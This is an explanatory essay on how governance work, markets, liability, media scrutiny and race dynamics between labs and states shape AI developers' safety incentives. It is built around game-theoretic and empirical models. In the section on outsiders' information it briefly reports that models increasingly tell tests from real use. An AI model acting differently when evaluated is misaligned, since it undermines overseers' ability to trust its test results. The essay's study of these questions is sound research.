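# How Work on Institutions, Norms and Public Attitudes Changes the Incentives of AI Developers

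## What indirect governance work is, and what moves an AI developer

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). It divides the field into technical and non-technical work. The technical work draws on computer science, engineering and mathematics, and produces, for example, methods for auditing a model or checking where a chip is. The non-technical work draws on politics, economics, law and philosophy.

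Non-technical governance work is research, advocacy, institution-building and persuasion about how companies develop AI. The people who do it write policy papers, run campaigns, set up standards bodies, brief legislators and journalists, and try to change what AI researchers regard as acceptable. Most of this work ultimately aims to influence the companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers") and the people who decide what those companies build and release. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) argue in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* that such work affects actual AI systems only if it affects some phase of their life, from design through testing and launch to monitoring.

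### Direct and indirect intervention

A direct intervention changes an AI system or a developer's decision. Examples include safety research that makes a model harder to misuse and a law that requires developers to test for a specific danger. An indirect intervention changes the conditions under which developers make decisions, so it affects those decisions only through other people, such as voters, customers, journalists, judges and colleagues.

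There is no sharp line between direct and indirect work. Suppose an advocacy group commissions a poll, finds that most voters in a state want independent tests of AI models before release, and builds a campaign on the result. A legislator notices and proposes a bill to require such tests. A developer's executives read the bill, judge that something like it will pass, and hire more testers before any vote. The testers' work is direct. The bill would be direct once it became law, but as a proposal it affects the developer only by changing what its executives expect. The campaign is less direct than the bill because it works through the legislator, and the poll is less direct still because it works through the campaign.

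Counting the people who had to respond along the way is more useful than arguing over what to call the campaign, because any of them could have failed to respond. If the campaign had a one-in-two chance of persuading the legislator, and the bill then had a one-in-two chance of changing what the developer did, the campaign had a one-in-four chance of producing any extra tests by that path. But a bill affects every developer that does business in the state, while a safety team usually works on one company's models.

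Whether work is technical is separate from whether it is indirect. Reuel and colleagues exclude engineering that directly makes AI systems safer from their survey, and catalogue tools that help others govern. For example, a method that lets an auditor verify a developer's claims about a model is entirely technical, but it changes nothing until an auditor uses it and the developer cares about the result. A statute can bind a developer directly, even though it contains no engineering.

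Authors also draw the boundary between direct and indirect work in different places. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, separates the levers an actor can use to shape AI from the pathways by which other people might influence whether the actor uses them. Cihon and colleagues draw the line inside the company, where an engineer acts directly by changing a design and indirectly by persuading management. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which covers risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, DiGiovanni prefers the words "targeted" and "broad", and calls the difference "more of a spectrum than binary". The guide counts coordination between AI companies and norms in research culture as targeted, and moral values and political institutions as broad. Under the definition above, however, promoting norms among researchers is indirect work. An author's claim that indirect work is neglected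 or overrated may therefore depend on what the author counts as indirect.

### Three outside reasons to be careful

Indirect work makes sense only if developers respond to their surroundings. Being careful costs them money. As Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a careful company pays for better data, tests and research into social effects. It may also release later than a rival and lose the advantage of being first, or turn down a lucrative product, such as a facial recognition tool that threatens civil liberties. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, ask what would lead a company that cares only about profit to accept these costs, and they find three outside sources of incentive.

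Market forces, liability law and regulation each give companies a reason to make their products safer. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous refuse it or pay less for it, and the company that sold it loses reputation and future sales. Liability law lets people sue over harm from a product, so the company bears part of the cost of that harm. Regulation, by a government or by the industry itself, sets requirements and penalties for breaking them. Liability law and regulation exist partly because market forces have gaps. In 2018, for example, Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A driver can choose another make of car, but a pedestrian whom the car might hit had no part in the sale. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it.

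Askell and colleagues argue that all three incentives apply to AI companies but appear weaker than in other industries. Market incentives work only if buyers can judge safety, and buyers of AI mostly cannot, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor plan when an accident might be irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its system is either, because neural networks, the systems of learned numerical connections behind modern AI, are hard to interpret. A developer that overrates the safety of its system will spend too little on safety, even if it acts in good faith.

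The position of outsiders has improved little since 2019. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, says that developers know what data they used, what problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Published scores do not supply the missing information. In one experiment described in the report, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a customer comparing scores would have missed the change. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes even the developer's own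 results harder to trust.

Liability works less well when the person harmed is not the buyer, as when a court uses a biased algorithmic tool to assess a defendant before trial. Some harms, such as declining trust in online sources, are too diffuse to trace to a single company. Others would be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the company's is only $100 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore benefit society but cost shareholders more than it saved them. The law is also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, since responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build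 applications on it, the firms that deploy them, and the users.

Regulation could in principle fix both defects, but regulators have as much trouble as everyone else understanding how AI systems work inside, and their rules may be too strict or too lax. Companies can also move to countries with looser rules. A major law takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computing power when a model answers, and a threshold based on training can miss these gains.

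Binding rules now exist. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks. In these policies, developers state which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess the effects of the new legal duties in detail, and most risk management was still voluntary.

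The shortage of information does the most to weaken these incentives, because customers, courts and regulators all depend on much the same facts about a system, and the developer holds most of them. Outside work that forces or persuades developers to disclose those facts would strengthen all three incentives. The shortage is also a reason to expect modest results from outside work, because a campaign that relies on customers to punish an unsafe developer is limited by what those customers know.

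Askell and colleagues add that competition can weaken whatever incentive remains, although they name five conditions, including trust between developers, that make mutual restraint more likely. They also say that if AI progress came in a sudden leap, the company that made it could gain so much, so quickly, that customers and courts would matter little. Restraining the company would then depend more on precautions taken beforehand, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight.

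### Extrinsic and intrinsic measures

The argument so far assumes that developers care only about profit. Askell and colleagues adopt this assumption as a worst case but do not believe it, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Many of the people who run these companies care how their products affect others.

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures from intrinsic ones. An extrinsic measure is a constraint or reward imposed by outsiders, such as a law, a fine or a grant with conditions, and is meant to work even on developers who do not want to be careful. An intrinsic measure aims to make developers want to build AI carefully, for example by cultivating norms among researchers. Either kind can be direct or indirect. For example, a customer boycott is an indirect, extrinsic measure,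 while a respected scientist talking a colleague out of a reckless project is a direct, intrinsic one.

Extrinsic measures usually need somebody to check compliance and punish breaches, but how much checking they need depends on how people react to them. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them, because owners accept the rule. A rule that people resent can have the opposite of its intended effect. Some believe, for example, that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead more people to burn it in protest. Baum argues that developers' reactions can likewise determine whether an outside measure succeeds, does little or backfires.

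When Baum wrote, there was little research on how AI researchers respond to outside pressure, so he borrowed evidence from other fields, and the flag example is a guess about a law that does not exist. Still, the argument may well apply more strongly to AI than to dog owners. Passers-by can see whether an owner has cleaned up, but a regulator who depends on a developer's own account of its tests cannot easily see whether the staff searched hard for dangerous behaviour or did the minimum. A rule that is this hard to check depends heavily on the goodwill of the people who carry it out. Even so, a developer who sincerely wants to test for longer may fear that a rival who tests less will get ahead.

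### Who decides inside a developer

"The developer" is shorthand for several groups with different powers and different things to lose. The survey by Cihon and colleagues gives the fullest account of these groups, but it predates the current AI boom and takes its examples mostly from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI.

Executives matter most from day to day. They set strategy, write the policies on what the company will release, create review bodies, and control pay and promotion. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, reviewing the social effects of earlier releases before deciding on the next. It also tied pay to adherence to its charter, which gave staff a personal stake in following it. Review bodies have only as much power as executives give them. Management at Axon, a supplier of police technology, took its ethics board's advice not to sell facial recognition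 to the police. Google disbanded an outside advisory council soon after launching it, amid an outcry over its membership. An executive who delays a product sees the loss in revenue or market position almost at once, while the benefit is often an avoided scandal or lawsuit, which is hard to take credit for.

Formally, the board of directors has ultimate responsibility for the company, sets its direction and appoints the chief executive. Shareholders can replace or sue directors who displease them, but this threat is limited. One study counted 205 campaigns by activist investors across all industries in 2019, which together won 76 board seats. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at Facebook, the founders held a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares, so outsiders who want to influence such a company through its board have to persuade the founders.

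Research leads make many decisions that never reach the board, such as which problem to work on, which method to try and what counts as a good result. Cihon and colleagues suggest that in groups doing fundamental research, academic norms, reputation among peers, conference requirements and personal values may influence these choices more than management does. A research lead therefore has professional standing at stake as well as a job, and that standing depends partly on people outside the company. But a state-of-the-art model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a research group presumably cannot spend that much without executives' approval.

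Other staff shape systems through many design and testing decisions, and can press management to change course. The mildest form of pressure is raising a concern in a project meeting. Cihon et al. report, based on what colleagues at AI companies told them, that this is common, though there is little public record of it. Open letters, walkouts and leaks to the press tend to have more effect but are riskier for staff, because management controls their careers. In 2021, skilled AI engineers had protection because they were hard to hire and replace, but Cihon et al. warned that staff influence could fade if the labour market changed.

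### Routes from outside work to a developer's decision

Outside work can reach these people by several routes, and a single campaign often uses more than one.

- Competitors watch each other, so a precaution that one company adopts can spread to its rivals, while one that costs it customers may discourage them.
- Journalists, researchers and nonprofit organisations expose a practice, and executives change it to protect the company's name and sales.
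- Campaigners raise public concern until legislators act or seem likely to, and developers adjust to the law or to the prospect of it.
- Courts, insurers and investors put a price on risk, which reaches executives and directors as damages, premiums or a dearer supply of capital.
- Employees who come to share an outside concern press their managers, who may give way if they cannot easily replace them.
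- Conferences, teachers and respected peers shape what researchers think responsible work looks like, and researchers carry those beliefs into their designs.
- Governments and civil society groups persuade developers to make public promises, then publish how well they keep them.

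## How competition between developers limits outside pressure

Pressure through any of these routes may fail to sway a developer that fears being overtaken by rivals, even if it would sway a monopoly. Developers face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by being less careful than the others. Such problems are not always bad for the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts the companies but helps their customers, but a race to cut safety testing can hurt both the companies and the public.

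### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each choose to be careful or careless without knowing what the other will do. If both are careful, each earns 3. If only one is careful, the careless one releases first and earns 4, while the careful one earns nothing. If both are careless, neither gets ahead, both sell a riskier product, and each earns 2. The numbers are invented for illustration.

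A earns more by being careless whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B is careful and 2 instead of 0 if B is careless. B reasons the same way, so both earn 2 when they could have earned 3 by being careful, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Outsiders can change the game by adding a penalty, r, for carelessness, which might be fines, damages, lost customers or good staff leaving. The table shows A's earnings first and B's second.

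| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − r |
| A is careless | 4 − r, 0 | 2 − r, 2 − r |

An outcome is stable if neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. When both are careful, a developer that turns careless gets 4 − r instead of 3, so mutual care is stable once r is above 1. When both are careless, a developer that turns careful gets 0 instead of 2 − r, so mutual carelessness stays stable until r passes 2. When r is between 1 and 2, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

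If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, care earns A an average of 3p and carelessness earns it 2p + 2 − r, so care is the better choice when p is greater than 2 − r. At r = 1.2, A has to be more than 80% sure that B will be careful. At r = 1.8, it only has to be more than 20% sure. When r is between 1 and 2, trust and norms can therefore change what developers choose, and each bit of extra pressure reduces the trust they need. When r is below 1, carelessness is the better choice even if A is certain that B will be careful. A campaign that raised r from 0.2 to 0.8 might take years and leave both developers behaving as before, while a smaller increase from 0.8 to 1.2 could make mutual care possible.

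Now suppose r falls on A alone, perhaps because A has the better-known brand or is the only one within a regulator's reach. B faces no penalty for carelessness, so B is careless whatever A does. A can then earn 0 by being careful or 2 − r by being careless. If r is below 2, A stays careless and earns less. If r is above 2, A becomes careful and earns nothing, while B earns 4. Only one developer is then careless instead of two, which may be some improvement, but the careless one is now in the lead.

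People inside the companies describe their position similarly. Axios reported in July 2026 (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that no lab is in a position to slow down alone. In June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

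The game makes cooperation look harder than it is in some respects. Real developers meet repeatedly, so each can punish a rival's carelessness later, and Askell and colleagues point out that this makes cooperation easier than in a single round. The game also assumes that being first is valuable. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if the advantage of being late is large enough, the payoff of 4 falls below 3 and the problem disappears. But the game also leaves out some difficulties. A real company may be careless without meaning to be, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its side of an agreement.

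### Which parts of the game outsiders can change

Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation from a general version of this game. Each corresponds to one of its numbers.

| Factor | In the game | Outside forces that can move it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the chance that the rival is careful | Disclosure and monitoring of safety work |
| Shared upside | 3, when both are careful | Customers who pay more for safer products |
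| Low exposure | 0, for being careful alone | Customers who stay with the careful developer |
| Low advantage | 4, for being careless alone | Fines, damages, lost sales |
| Shared downside | 2, when both are careless | Fines, damages, lost sales |

Regulation and liability mainly change the last two payoffs, as r did above. Customers can change all four, but only if they can tell safe products from unsafe ones, and they mostly cannot.

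Low exposure gets less attention than penalties, but the two work well together. With a penalty of r = 1.5, A needs to be at least half sure that B will be careful before choosing care itself. If government departments and other large buyers stayed with the careful developer, so that it earned 1 instead of 0 when its rival was careless, care would become the better choice whatever the rival did (3 against 2.5, or 1 against 0.5). Without a penalty, carelessness would still earn more despite the buyers' support (4 against 3, or 2 against 1).

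Trust may be the factor that non-technical governance work can change most easily, because it depends on what developers believe about each other, and some of those beliefs may be wrong. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much rivals' interests conflict, and making it widely known when several companies share a concern. They also warn that trust and distrust are both self-reinforcing. If a company visibly trusts a rival less, the rival has a reason to trust it less in return.

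Outsiders have much less control over how closely matched the leading developers are and how much winning is worth. Companies gain more from cutting corners when the race is close, so each has more reason to expect its rivals to do it.

### When knowing more about rivals adds to the danger

The two-developer game treats care as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) instead models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. Most later models of AI races build on this paper.

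There are n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is high, capability affects who wins more than safety choices do. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

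A team that gives up a little safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but it also slightly raises the chance of disaster in all the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two effects balance when s equals µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety once µ is at least en. Danger therefore grows with the number of teams and with their enmity. If µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams without this knowledge run no risk of disaster, but five run a 60% risk.

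Information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With the same two teams, the formulas give a risk of 0% if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both are public. When each team knows only its own capability, a team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, so it takes the greatest risks when the other team is close behind. Halving the enmity reduces the 33% and 42% risks to about 19% and 23%. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If µ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both capabilities are public.

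Later models have qualified this result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh departs further from the original result. In that model, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace.

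This disagreement matters for outside groups that push for disclosure, but the effect of disclosure depends on what developers disclose. Details of a rival's precautions help a developer judge whether the rival is taking as much care as it is. A rival's test scores show how close the race is, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of information raises the risk. A single test report often contains both. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who could use the information to reward care, so it cannot show that disclosure is harmful overall. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They prefer merging teams, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims as remedies.

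### An experimental race

All of this is theory about how rational players would behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played a simple race game in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The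 chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Each had an incentive to deviate, because a player who chose Unsafe once while the other stayed Safe would win the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 10% even under the highest cap. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Only the 60% and 90% versions posed a collective action problem, because under the 10% cap two players who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

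Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: players would choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and a separate test of each player's appetite for risk would predict unsafe choices. But unsafe choices were equally common under both caps, and appetite for risk did not predict them. The researchers added the 10% group afterwards.

The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were ahead played Unsafe less, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).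 Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, those who were ahead played Unsafe more, if anything.

An experiment like this can show that people given certain incentives tend to take risks when a rival does, but not how strongly a company would respond after months of argument among executives, lawyers and engineers. It also cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because there was no comparison group without rivals. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from a careless AI developer would fall on others, which presumably makes carelessness more tempting.

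In the two-developer game, pressure on A alone could not change what B did. But if developers copy what they see their rivals do, pressing one to take a visible precaution may lead another to take it too. Visible carelessness may spread in the same way. The experiment fits this but does not establish it, since the researchers found the pattern only after their own predictions had failed.

### Could a state gain by pausing?

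One answer to the failure of pressure on only some developers is a law that binds every developer in a country. The usual objection is that developers elsewhere, especially in China, would then win. The collective action problem is then between states rather than companies, and several recent papers examine whether it really prevents states from regulating.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, or pause. Racing is faster but carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both states. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and uses C for the harm from losing control of the system. C can be far larger than anything a state could win, whereas in Armstrong's model a disaster could be no worse than losing to a hated rival.

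When neither state is ahead and the winner takes everything, their formulas give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each state does better by pausing, even if the other races. Between these thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, just as mutual care and mutual carelessness were when r was between 1 and 2. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is clearly ahead, it may also pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other races to catch up.

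Roussel and colleagues' model is more favourable to pausing than it first appears, because its two pausing states still compete and one of them reaches superintelligence with no risk. A real moratorium would keep both from reaching it for as long as the moratorium lasted. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the harsher assumption that nobody gains anything if nobody builds. Mutual pausing is then stable only if the chance of doom is greater than 1/(1 + k), where doom is k times as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough. At the 15% chance that Roussel and colleagues use, doom has to be at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in their own model.

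Even on the harsher assumption, a state whose leaders take catastrophe seriously can rationally choose not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view, arguing that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of damage to liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could rely on the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more guarded in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, countries may still speed up when the perceived costs exceed the benefits of being first, although cooperation becomes more stable.

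In these models, leaders act on the cost they perceive, so indirect work can try to change perceptions without passing any rules. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is already rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, President Biden's order on AI safety later that year and the new government safety institutes that followed. The trend is less steady than they suggest. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that President Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office, and that his administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Two of the moratorium paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter. A shared interest in pausing would not be enough if neither state could check that the other had stopped.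 Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but leave it out of their model.

### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could, like an actual race, encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They proposed looking for other ways to frame the technology that would encourage collaboration.

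Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, describe how talk of an AI race could become self-fulfilling. When one country announces that it is racing and spends accordingly, the other sees a threat and spends more, and the first takes this as proof that it was right. There is a little direct evidence of this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025 said the American plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

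Transformer has much more evidence that companies have used the race as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In the two-developer game, using this argument is an effort to keep r low for everyone. These cases do not show that any bill would have passed without the argument.

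The evidence on whether the argument is true differs for companies and for states. By most accounts, companies really are racing. Abraham and colleagues note that companies explicitly aim to build AI that matches people at most tasks, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed staff to work 60-hour weeks to get there first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of the same goal. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, such as competition for a small pool of researchers.

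The claim that the American and Chinese governments are racing towards the same goal has less support. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes the contrast in its title. According to Transformer, China's main blueprint for AI focuses on spreading applications through the economy and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence, while its latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and fear that American policy could provoke it into doing so. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the competition with China is real but that Washington has misunderstood important parts of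 it.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead would last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked. If rivals catch up this quickly, being first is worth less, which should weaken the urge to race. But quick copying also keeps rivals close together, and in Armstrong's model a leader gives up the most safety when a rival is close behind.

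Challenging the story about China could therefore help outside work by weakening a common argument against rules that would bind all American developers at once. It would do much less about the race among those developers, who would still compete with each other even if China had no AI industry.

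## Reputation with users, customers and the press

Developers compete for users, so bad publicity ought to hurt them. In May 2024 Google began answering some searches with short AI-written summaries. When a user asked why cheese was not sticking to a pizza, the summary suggested adding glue to the sauce. A post about it went viral, news outlets repeated the story, and Google changed the feature. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) use this episode in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* to ask whether the media could push developers towards safety where laws are missing.

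The glue answer was easy to punish because anyone who read it could see what was wrong, but most faults are harder to spot. Publicity can make an AI system safer through lost sales only if someone investigates, an outlet publishes the finding, buyers believe it, enough of them switch, and the developer learns why they left.

Investigating a developer is expensive because the developer holds the records. A reporter who suspects that staff cut a safety test short needs a source inside the company or has to pay for outside tests. Editors may prefer a simpler story, since a ridiculous chatbot answer makes a better headline than a small rise in the rate of bad medical advice. Buyers who read the report will also read the developer's denial, and may not know which to believe. Even those who believe the report may stay with the product because the rival's is worse or has the same fault. Sales rise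 and fall for many reasons, so executives may never connect a loss with the fault. If they do, they may find it cheaper to improve the company's image than to fix the system.

### How many users have to pay attention

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues study several of these steps in a mathematical model. A developer offers either a safe or an unsafe product, and a user decides whether to adopt it. Adoption earns the developer b, and making the product safe costs an extra c. The user gains from a safe product and loses more from an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart. Some users always adopt, some never do, and others follow a careless media outlet whose verdicts are no better than chance. The rest pay for an outlet that investigates and gives the right verdict with probability q.

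Only the users who follow the investigative outlet give developers a reason to be safe. The others treat safe and unsafe products alike, so they bring both kinds of developer the same sales. Followers of the investigative outlet adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If they make up a share g of all users, a safe developer earns (2q − 1)bg more from sales than an unsafe one. Safety pays when this is more than c, which means that

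g > c / ((2q − 1)b)

Suppose adoption is worth 10 to the developer and safety costs 4. If the outlet is right 90% of the time, half of all users have to follow it before safety is worth its cost. At 80% accuracy, the required share rises to 67%. At 60%, it would be 200%, so safety is not worth its cost however many users follow the outlet. Accuracy has to be above 70% even if every user follows the outlet.

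Users also need a reason to keep following the investigative outlet. In one of the paper's examples, b is 0.4, c is 0.2 and q is 0.9, so 62.5% of users have to follow it. Their payoffs imply that following it is their best choice only when about 30% to 88% of products are safe. If fewer are safe, users do better to adopt nothing. If more are safe, they do better to trust every product, because the outlet costs money and sometimes warns them off a good one.

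The result is often a cycle. Good reporting gives developers an incentive to be safe, products become safer, users stop checking, and developers cut corners until checking becomes worthwhile again. The system can also collapse, leaving no safe products and no users. In this example, it cycled when half of the developers were safe at the start and collapsed when only 45% were. With a lower cost of safety and a more expensive outlet, 38.6% of nearly 1.2 million starting points led to collapse. Collapse was not permanent in a second version, where users and developers occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

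Because so many people already use AI, the cycle of public attention seems the more relevant warning. A safety scandal may attract attention for a while, but by the time a developer improves its record, customers may have stopped looking.

The model understates the pressure on developers in one respect. Its users adopt nothing when they reject a product, whereas real users can move to a rival, which hurts a developer more when the two are racing. The model overstates the pressure in other respects, because it assumes that outlets have no political or commercial bias, that each user follows only one outlet, and that unsafe products harm only the people who use them. Users have much less reason to pay for news about a fault that would harm strangers.

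### What makes reporters investigate

In that model, an investigative outlet always exists for anyone willing to pay. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) instead treats journalists and other commentators as players with their own interests. A commentator who investigates spends resources and always reports correctly. One who does not investigate saves those resources but is wrong with probability p. Correct reports improve a commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it.

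Their equations imply that investigation pays when

share of users who follow commentators × p × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

Suppose every user follows commentators, p is one half and the penalty is 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, any reward is enough. If it costs 5, the reward must exceed 9. At that same cost, the reward must exceed 19 if only half of users follow commentators. In simulations with a low reward and a low penalty, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

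A small audience therefore gives developers less reason to be safe and journalists less reason to find out whether they are. Non-technical governance work can help by paying for investigations or protecting sources, both of which make investigating easier. It may also lead regulators to do less. In the model, when commentators reliably investigated developers, regulators stopped paying for proper checks of their own, and safety then depended on the press continuing to investigate. When commentators investigated the regulators instead, active regulation remained necessary.

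### Businesses that buy AI models

Many of a developer's customers are businesses that build its model into their own services, and they could lose their own customers if the model misbehaves. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose reputation suffers because its customer-service chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

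In Tsoy's model, one developer sells several competing businesses access to its AI. The developer first decides how much to spend on making the AI safer, then bargains with each business over its fee. Each business can add safety training of its own before competing for customers. The businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. But more competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces the profits from which each business would recover its spending.

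The developer has a weaker incentive because, in the main version of the model, it bears no liability or loss of reputation when a client's chatbot misbehaves. It gains from safety only by charging higher fees. Suppose a $10 million safety project would save ten travel agencies $2 million each. The project is worth $20 million to them, but if the developer can bargain for only 40% of that in fees, it would earn $8 million, less than the project costs, so it does not go ahead. The agencies would gain by paying for the project together, but each negotiates alone. This collective action problem among customers adds to the one among developers.

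In this model, a scandal that embarrasses the agencies works much like a fine, because both raise the cost of an accident, which leads to more spending on safety. But Tsoy's results cover only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and exclude catastrophic risks. A travel agency has a commercial reason to pay for better advice about cancellations, but no comparable reason to pay for tests of whether the same AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

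### OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses

Press coverage sometimes leads a company to change its behaviour before any customer has had time to leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI removed the clauses after the coverage. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite this as an example of the media influencing a company's inner workings.

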